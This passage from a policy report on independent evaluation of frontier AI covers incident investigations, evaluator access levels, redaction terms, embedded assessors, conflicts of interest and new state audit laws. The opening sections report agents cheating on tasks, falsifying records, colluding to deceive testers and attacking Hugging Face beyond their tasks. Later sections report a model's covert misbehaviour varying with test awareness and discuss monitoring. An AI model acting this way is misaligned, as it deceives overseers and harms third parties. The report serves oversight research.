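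The extra visits improved the result, but they depended on OpenAI's invitation. Some LessWrong readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to how tightly OpenAI had limited the investigation, while another pointed out that the company had twice given the team more access when the first arrangement proved inadequate. An investigator with a legal right to the records could have insisted on them from the beginning.

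Even with the fuller records, the evidence had gaps. A small part of the agents' communication was missing. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also relied on small samples for some questions. In 30 randomly chosen transcripts, for example, nine agents (30%) had received work that could be traced back to the coordinating agent, but the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

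The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. A developer should therefore keep a second record that its agents cannot alter.

The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. It revealed much about what the agents did and why, but could not show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, and whether agents deceived people or colluded.

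### What METR told the Senate

On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Rogue AI* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, 2026) lists the heads of two laboratories among the witnesses, METR's president Chris Painter and Apollo Research's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do.

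Most of what he told the senators about the July incident came from the investigation. He described agents that found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, and he called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of this larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). This matters for policy because better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack, but it would not have stopped the agents from working together to deceive the people testing them.

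Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots" and recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. He also asked developers to preserve people's ability to read their models' reasoning. When a senator asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form humans could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months." One OpenAI model had already produced reasoning that was partly not in English and that researchers could not fully understand. If such reasoning became common, it would weaken METR's argument from the spring that monitors could catch agents by reading what they wrote, and investigators would lose their best evidence about motive.

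The senators asked questions that went beyond what the testers could answer. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause. Others argued about whether stricter rules would help China. An investigation can help answer Hawley's question by establishing what an agent did and what the developer knew, but legislators and courts have to decide who should pay. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, pointed out that many incidents may never become public, which would limit the evidence available.

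### What an incident proves and what a test proves

An incident is strong evidence that something can happen. Since July, a developer can no longer argue that agents running separately would not organise a joint attack on another company, however many clean tests supported that claim. An incident can also expose a danger that nobody thought to test for. A laboratory that ran 300 trials with one agent at a time would have learned nothing about what hundreds of agents might do together. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

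Two incidents with similar results can support different conclusions about a model. In Irregular's test, the model attacked a real website that it apparently took for a simulated one, which is mainly evidence that the test was badly contained and that the model failed to notice the website was real. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were going beyond their tasks and continued, which is much stronger evidence that a model will knowingly break rules to get a passing score.

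Incidents are poor evidence of how often something happens. Seven hundred agents joined the attack, but they were responding to one another's messages, so for estimating a rate, the attack was closer to one failure than to 700. People also hear only about incidents that someone noticed and reported. A planned test avoids both problems because the laboratory decides how many independent trials to run and examines every one, but the resulting rate applies only to the situations it tested.

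For the same reason, a lack of incidents is weaker evidence than it may appear. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10,000 separate jobs with no known serious misbehaviour. If the company would have noticed every case, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.03%. If it notices only one case in ten, the bound is 0.3%. In its spring report, METR treated some absences of evidence as informative. This is reasonable only to the extent that the companies would have detected any such incidents and told METR about them.

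Planned tests are also better at identifying causes. The impossible tasks, an unusually persistent model, a way to communicate and a false belief about the scorer may all have contributed to the July incident. The records show that all four were present, but not which were necessary. To find out, a laboratory could recreate the situation in a properly isolated environment and change one condition at a time, first making every task solvable and then removing the means of communication. AI Security Institute researchers had already used replications to study why Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test.

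Recreating the July event at its original scale would be expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free, mostly to understand what had already happened. A rerun with thousands of agents would probably require the developer's permission and computers.

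## What laboratories may see and what they may publish

Outsiders need a developer's permission for almost all serious work on the leading models. The developer owns the model, the computers it runs on and the records of its behaviour, so it decides what a laboratory sees. It usually also has some control over what the laboratory publishes. A laboratory cannot support a strong claim if it saw little. Even if it saw a great deal, it has to ask readers to trust its judgement when it may not describe what it saw.

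### What each kind of access can support

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. Testers describe access to a model as black-box if they see only its outputs, grey-box if they see some internal information, and white-box if they can examine its internal activity and its weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training. The boundaries between these levels are not strict. For example, Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's raw written reasoning as black-box, although ordinary customers rarely see it.

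| What the laboratory gets | A claim it can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model gave a dangerous answer | Whether a refusal hides a skill |
| Written reasoning | The agent knew it was breaking a rule | What the agent did not write down |
| A version without safeguards | The model lacks a skill, and is not just refusing | How well the safeguards work |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Some extra training does not bring out the skill | What the model does without that training |
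| Weights and internal activity | The model probably recognised a test it did not mention | Exactly what the internal signal means |
| Documents | The developer ran its tests as it reported | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | Daily practice matches the written policy | What staff do not know or will not say |
| More time | A low score probably does not come from rushed work | Faults that no current method detects |

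If the hospital agent refuses every request to attack another computer, testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, would help to show whether the agent is capable of such an attack. The laboratory would still have to try to get past the ordinary version's refusals to find out how easily a criminal could do so.

Grey-box access can make rare behaviour much easier to measure. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A laboratory that can see these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose the command that switches off the hospital's security logs has three tokens, and the agent gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005:

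0.1 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.00001

The agent would write that command about once in 100,000 attempts. A laboratory that could only read outputs would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The calculation covers only one wording of the command in one situation, and the agent might switch off the logs in some other way. Charnock and colleagues also warn that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out a model's size and design, which gives developers a reason to withhold the probabilities.

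Fine-tuning a model during testing is most important when customers can train it further or anyone can download it, because an attacker could fine-tune it too. A laboratory that has not fine-tuned the model can say only that it is safe as delivered.

The case for giving laboratories deeper access to models rests largely on evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, cite figures from an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When the testers removed passages of reasoning in which the model considered that it might be under evaluation, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A laboratory with standard black-box access could not have measured this because, like an ordinary customer, it cannot edit a model's reasoning partway through a task.

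Editing the text deals only with suspicion that a model writes down. To find unwritten suspicion, Apollo wants access to the model's internal activity and, if the developer has one, a way to weaken the pattern linked to suspicion. It also proposes that outside testers get whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer shows that the outside testers don't need it.

Apollo goes too far when it tells evaluators to assume that awareness materially affects every black-box result. Hsu and Arnesen, for instance, found that telling agents they were in a test made no significant difference. But a laboratory that cannot look inside a model will struggle to find out whether awareness affects the results of its own test, which is reason enough for the request. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

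Documents and interviews support claims about the developer. The full records of its tests would show whether it reported its worst result or its best. A less demanding substitute is an attestation, the developer's formal confirmation of a statement. For example, OpenAI once confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had to take OpenAI's word for this, but a company takes a bigger risk by confirming something false than by staying silent.

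Access to a model is less useful when a laboratory has little time to test it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Longer tests cause delay, and the developer may keep changing the model while they run, so the laboratory may end up testing a version that nobody will use.

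Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs, written reasoning, versions without safeguards | Mostly basic | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the responses of safety filters | How the developer ran its own tests | Models with significantly greater abilities |
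| 3 | Also internal activity and the filters themselves | Full internal test records and details of the training data | Models whose release depends on the result |

Laboratories get at least 20 business days at levels 1 and 2, and more at level 3. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer level 2 today, using safeguards that other industries already use for outside inspectors.

Labels like these would help readers, because "We found no dangerous skill" is a much weaker statement at level 1 than at level 3. But a single label can hide gaps in a laboratory's access. A laboratory with white-box access for only three days would have little time to use it, and one with extensive documentation but no white-box access still couldn't look inside the model for a hidden backdoor.

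### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne describe the main obstacle to deeper access in *Ensuring Mutual Privacy is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* (2025). Developers want to protect their models and trade secrets, and laboratories want to protect their unseen test questions. Running a test on the developer's computers puts the questions at risk. If the developer gives the laboratory the model's files instead, a thief could steal the model by breaking into the laboratory rather than the developer.

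Developers have some reason to worry that laboratories could leak their information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers targeted its systems twice in 2026. In March they stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident, but failed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. To limit what a leak could reveal, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

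One technical remedy is a **secure enclave**, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer and the laboratory first inspect and agree on a test program. The enclave then produces a digital fingerprint of the program it is running, so both sides can check that nobody has swapped it. The developer sends in its model and the laboratory sends in its questions, both encrypted, and the program runs the test. Only the agreed output, such as a total score, leaves the enclave.

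Neither side has to trust the other with its secrets, but if only the score comes out, the laboratory cannot read the model's attempts and so cannot tell whether the model cheated. The developer would have to release the records of those attempts as well, at least to the laboratory. The two sides also need a way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers will use. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone has to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before laboratories can rely on them for large models.

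A **contractual remedy** lets the laboratory see the developer's secrets but restricts what it repeats. The laboratory signs a non-disclosure agreement, reads the unredacted material and drafts its report. The developer then marks confidential details for removal. The laboratory removes them, but keeps the right to tell readers that it did so and whether its conclusions depend on the missing details. In return, the developer can promise not to keep the test questions or train on them, though the laboratory may be unable to verify this.

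A laboratory's right to disclose redactions burdens the developer little and helps readers a good deal. Asked about METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato said METR had removed details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of it had affected the conclusions. For the first sabotage review that year, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could judge whether the public version would mislead anyone.

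### The terms of five engagements

These are the terms of five recent engagements. (A dash marks a term that is unconfirmed.)

| Engagement | Access | Veto | Redaction | Exit | Disclosure of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers, February to March 2026 | Best internal models, raw reasoning, answers to questions | None over the joint report | Each company's own non-public information | Silent, until the company approved its disclosures | Only if METR judged them highly relevant |
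| METR's review of 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Yes | Any part; Anthropic removed nothing | A veto would have had the same effect | METR stated that there were none |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | – | Any non-public information | – | METR could disclose them and say whether its findings depended on them |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Close to an employee's | None | Narrow | – | – |
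| OpenAI's agreements with four laboratories, November 2026 | On site, within an agreed scope | Laboratories publish independently | Confidential information; OpenAI may also ask for a delay | – | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

A veto or a silent exit can distort the public record even if nobody uses it to change the wording of a report. Suppose ten companies join a project and the three with the worst results leave. Readers see seven fairly reassuring results and have no reason to suspect that three are missing. Four companies appear in METR's spring report, and the project's terms would have let a fifth withdraw without readers knowing. Similarly, the October review is weaker evidence because Anthropic could have blocked it.

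The wording of a redaction statement matters too. In the spring pilot, METR reported that, except where noted, companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that they had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that judging importance was subjective. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small edits in response, but did not ask for their approval.

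This was an improvement on earlier contracts, under which METR had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. But the change has been uneven. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under a veto in October because they had started before Anthropic announced its new terms. They made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future.

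The November assessment had a stronger rule on disclosure and much heavier redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them, saying these confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

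In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

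Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says it worries that the information would help competitors, but a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. A leak is still possible, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members and an expert adviser read the report in a supervised room, without taking copies.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to secrecy more broadly. She calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and points out that companies do not make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Talk of auditors "verifying" safety is therefore premature, and nobody can develop good standards from opaque judgements. A confidential verdict may still help the company that receives it, but other researchers cannot learn from it or find its mistakes.

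Some evidence, such as the weak points of a safeguard, has to stay secret. Anthropic could also argue that helping rivals to move faster is dangerous. Neither reason justifies withholding evidence merely because it is awkward or commercially useful, but at present the developer usually decides which evidence is too dangerous to release.

### The dispute over embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is a laboratory employee who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as the developer's own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners and describes its aim as closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's. The six METR staff embedded at Anthropic have company equipment and office space. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*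 (2026), they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. A Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, reports that they may consult internal models, source code and training data. But each assessor has a defined project. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to check how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's scoring.

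OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of laboratories but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment.

The best argument for embedding is that outsiders cannot answer some questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project for six people on whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They plan to examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Someone who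 can only send questions to a finished model cannot observe its training or internal use. People on site also learn what to ask for. The investigators of the July hack needed three visits partly because they discovered only gradually which records were missing.

A developer may give a laboratory less access than it agreed to. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Without such an explanation, readers might have taken an inconclusive result as mild reassurance.

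Critics of embedding worry more about dependence. After its spring pilot, METR acknowledged that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this shaped some of its choices, even though its staff did not work inside the companies as the six now do at Anthropic. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

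Leaving out a weak, marginal claim is normal editing, but METR was making these decisions about companies whose cooperation it would need again, and readers cannot see the individual cases. METR stands by its conclusions. A reader who commented on the report was less comfortable, saying that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Embedding could increase that pressure. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, yet its embedded assessors work in its offices and on its equipment, and would have to stop if it withdrew access. They may also make friends at the company or hope for a job there. OpenAI's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and METR promises to disclose any conflict it has not managed to remove. These measures deal better with obvious conflicts than with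 a gradual reluctance to upset colleagues.

Access does not guarantee a sound finding either. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. METR's work supports her point, since after eleven weeks at Anthropic it could still give only a rough estimate of how much faster progress had become. Lorica notes that even then METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

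Embedding is worth these risks for questions about training and internal use, because outsiders can't answer them properly. A laboratory could limit the dependence by rotating its staff and having colleagues who never worked on site challenge the findings before publication. For questions about a released model, such as whether it can attack a hospital's network, a second laboratory that has no relationship with the developer can repeat the test. METR already tests Chinese models this way.

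## Who pays, chooses and licenses the laboratory

Few laboratories that test the leading models are free of ties to the developers. A developer normally chooses which laboratory to invite, and also pays the laboratory when the work is commercial. A laboratory that hopes to be invited again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

### When a company picks its own tester

Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to the way banks bought credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to judge how risky their securities were, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors trusted the top ratings on securities backed by risky mortgages. The value of those securities collapsed along with the housing market.

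A developer that shops around for a laboratory can mislead readers even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose a model is a borderline case, and each competent laboratory has an independent 30% chance of judging it acceptable. A developer that hires one laboratory has a 30% chance of a favourable report, but one that hires four and publishes only the best report has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Requiring developers to name every laboratory they hired would expose this selection but would not stop a laboratory from being lenient.

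A laboratory's reputation offers some protection against lenient testing, since a favourable report is worth little from a tester known to approve everything. But reputation only works if people eventually find out which reports were wrong. If a test house passes a dangerous kettle, customers will soon get electric shocks, but a laboratory could wrongly accept that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe without anyone noticing for years.

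### A trial with factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict of interest comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Four economists worked with the regulator to test an alternative (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

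In the two-year experiment, researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system allocated auditors at random, so plants could not choose their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

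Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, when about 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit.

The plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Those plants were most at risk from an accurate report, because the regulator could order a factory to close.

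Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that adopted only central payment for AI testing might not get the same results.

### Which of the changes would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest arrangement to copy, since it needs a law and a bank account but no advance in the science of testing. The fee would have to cover the cost of thorough testing, because a laboratory that loses money on every extra day will stop early no matter who pays it.

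Random assignment would work well for routine jobs that many firms can do, such as checking whether a developer followed its own written procedures. It would be much harder for specialised tests. Perhaps only two or three laboratories can run a sound trial of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, and some may have a conflict of interest or no free staff. A random choice between two laboratories would still stop the developer from picking the friendlier one, but the developer would know both well.

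Repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney with a meter and get a reading that everyone accepted. An AI laboratory can do something similar with a fixed set of questions and a saved copy of the model, but for harder tests there may be no correct result to check against. In their first joint exercise, for example, the government institutes got different reading scores for one model because they had prepared it differently. If an overseer punished laboratories for every such difference, it would punish honest ones too.

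For the same reason, paying AI laboratories for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat's second year, would be risky. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a partial substitute from forensic science, in which organisers slip test cases with known answers into a laboratory's ordinary work. Staff cannot save their best efforts for the tests if they don't know which cases are tests. This method would work better for checking how staff read test records than for checking broad judgements about catastrophic risk.

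Repeat checks are much more effective when the developer cannot choose its tester. They deter a lenient report only if

chance of detection × penalty > profit from leniency

Suppose a laboratory expects to make $1 million in profit from a developer over the next five years, and would lose all of it by writing a harsh report. If an overseer repeats the work behind one report in ten and always recognises a lenient one, the penalty for leniency has to exceed $10 million to deter it, which could bankrupt a small laboratory. If a central body instead assigns all future work at random, a lenient report earns the laboratory nothing extra, so a modest penalty is enough.

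### Four ways to pay for testing

| Who pays | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer being tested | The audits that Illinois will require | The company that creates the risk bears the cost | Leniency can win repeat work |
| Donors, while the developer gives access | METR | There is no fee to lose | The developer can withdraw access |
| Taxpayers | The British and American institutes | There is no client to please | Budgets and goals change with governments |
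| All developers, through a levy | None yet for AI | Payment no longer depends on the result | It needs a law and new institutions |

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still depends on developers for access to their models and free use of them. Kalkar and colleagues add that when a developer can choose whether to be evaluated, it sets the terms even if it pays the evaluator nothing.

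A government-funded laboratory does not depend on developers for money, but it is exposed to political pressure. For example, the American institute's agreements and mission changed to suit a new administration. Public salaries may also be too low to attract people whom developers want to hire.

New York is combining private and public money. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that the state's new centre will bring together more than 80 scientists to test the most advanced models. The centre has $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, an initial $25 million from the state university system, and further state support. It can also use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project. Having several funders makes the centre less dependent on any one of them. But its scientists will stay at their own institutions,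 so it will need to know who funds the rest of their research.

A levy can make developers pay for testing while someone independent chooses the laboratory, but only if the law separates payment from choice. If developers could direct the levy to a laboratory of their choice, it would have much the same problem as a direct fee.

### Two proposals for a shared fund

Kalkar and colleagues want legislation that makes companies pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. The fund would pay independent verification organisations (IVOs) to evaluate the companies' systems. One body, which need not be part of the government, would decide which organisations qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluations and pay for them. Developers would contribute first, and companies that use AI but don't develop it would join as the market grew.

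Suppose a developer needs a test of a new agent's hacking skill. Qualified laboratories would bid by submitting plans that state the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject any bid that fell short on skill or security before comparing prices. If several laboratories remained, the committee could rotate the work among them. The developer could object to the committee's choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

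The laboratory would receive its fee in stages, for example after collecting the data and after delivering the final assessment. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator would not see the findings, so that they could not influence its later decisions. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original laboratory could block.

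The plan covers two of the three changes from Gujarat well, and the reserve could pay for the third. But its precedents are weaker than they look. Kalkar and colleagues borrow much of the design from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American companies and is funded by a compulsory fee. That fee pays for the supervision, and companies still hire their own auditors. Drug companies likewise pay fees for the US regulator to review their evidence, but they run the clinical trials themselves. These examples show that a government can collect the money, but the Gujarat trial is better evidence that assigning the testers helps.

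Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions in the plan do not exist yet. The shortage of qualified laboratories is another obstacle, and the fund would spend part of its money on training and grants to newcomers. Until those efforts succeeded, rotation would often send the same people back to developers they had already tested.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes something similar at the federal level. A clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits and help to finance new firms. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so the government should oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing. However, the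 clearinghouse would itself be federal, so a politicised administration could put pressure on it through its rules for accreditation and assignment.

The main difference is that the clearinghouse's industry fee would be opt-in. A voluntary scheme could start sooner and would meet less resistance from developers. But it would attract the companies that expect good reports, and those with the most to hide could stay out or leave after a bad one. Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fee is therefore better for models that could do serious harm. An opt-in scheme could be a useful trial of how to assign auditors, provided it published the names of companies that left.

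For now, federal policy is moving the other way. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed a "voluntary accord", under which developers would continue to choose and pay their own evaluators.

### Dependence without payment

Even a perfectly designed fund would draw its testers from a small community. Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter, so they could miss the same danger even if neither wants to please the other.

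Many testers have also worked for developers, or may want to. Financial regulation has the same difficulty, because the people who understand banks best have often worked in them. A total ban on such moves would shrink an already small pool of experts, so most rules restrict when people can move. California's AB 1405, a law on AI auditors, forbids registered auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions of the bill also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. That restriction does not appear in the summary of the final law.

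Under the shorter ban, an auditor who hopes to work for the developer can write a lenient report and apply for a job there days later. A one-year waiting period would make that plan less attractive and would be only a small burden on auditors who have no such plan.

Kalkar and colleagues propose two rules that are easier to write. The first would remove anyone from an evaluation who holds shares in the company, or whose close family does. The second would forbid laboratories to sell advice to companies they evaluate, much as US law already restricts the services that financial auditors can sell to their clients. Without the second rule, a laboratory could charge little for the test and make most of its profit by helping to fix the problems, which would give the developer another way to reward it.

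The fear of losing access needs a different remedy, because developers can cut off a laboratory's access without spending anything. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator with binding powers should settle disputes over what a laboratory may see. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer that withheld its records would receive that finding instead of a pass. These measures would protect laboratories better than a developer's promise of good behaviour, but they require a legal right to the evidence.

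Shared ideas are the hardest of these ties to regulate. Governments could include people from other fields, such as hospital safety or accident investigation, and ask a second team with a different background to check the most important judgements. Nobody has shown how much this would change the findings, and newcomers would need time to learn how AI systems fail.

### Licensing a laboratory and requiring a test

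A licence determines who may do a job or use a title. It does not oblige anyone to hire the licence holder. A government can also do the reverse, and make companies hire an auditor without saying in advance which auditors are good enough. The new laws and proposals differ mainly in which of these they do:

| Law or proposal | Status | Who is covered | Who licenses or designates testers | What is compulsory |
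|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Laboratories that want IVO status | Government Operations Agency | No test; designated IVOs report each year |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors | The same agency keeps a register | Registration from 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | AI systems whose companies volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | No test |
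| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Large developers of the most capable models | Nobody | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act and state centre | Duties begin January 2027 | Developers of the most capable models | Nobody | Publication and incident reports; no outside audit |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | The most capable models | The federal AI centre | Audits twice a year |
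| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large developers | Department of Commerce | Assessments twice a year |
| EU AI Act, conformity bodies | In force; duties for high-risk systems come later | Makers of high-risk systems | National authorities | An assessment, often by the maker itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 84 | In force | Public authorities that need tests or advice | European Commission | No test by developers |
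| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Developers that sign it | Nobody | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |

California has chosen to license independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs and procedures for removing them. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule prevents the most direct form of influence, but a developer who dislikes the result can still hire a different IVO the next year.

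SB 813 also requires an IVO to have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Embedded assessors may find this requirement hard to meet because they work inside the developer. The agency will have to decide whether contracts and conflict-of-interest policies are enough to keep their laboratories independent.

The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO. They may do so anyway because a court can consider an audit carried out to a recognised standard, although the audit does not settle the case. Connecticut's pilot goes further by letting companies that pass obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Such incentives create demand for testing, but they also make a favourable report more valuable. Because companies still choose their tester, lenient testers would benefit most.

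Under AB 1405, by contrast, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California from 2029 without registering. A register lets the public see who the auditors are and report misconduct, but registering does not prove that an auditor is skilled. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a laboratory that measures a model's hacking ability for its own research would not have to register.

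**Illinois** requires audits but does not license auditors. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the requirement applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must be independent, have technical expertise in the safety of such models, and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explaining any failures. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send the report to the state. DLA Piper (2026) calls the audit the main difference between this law and similar laws in California and New York.

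The developer still hires the auditor, and no agency approves the choice beforehand. The law also calls for generally accepted auditing standards, which hardly exist for the most capable models. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own safety framework, so it is not a new test of the model.

California's licence and Illinois's mandate would be stronger if combined. Illinois could accept only auditors that California or a similar body had designated, and the state could assign them to developers. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so it will have a way to collect money from them.

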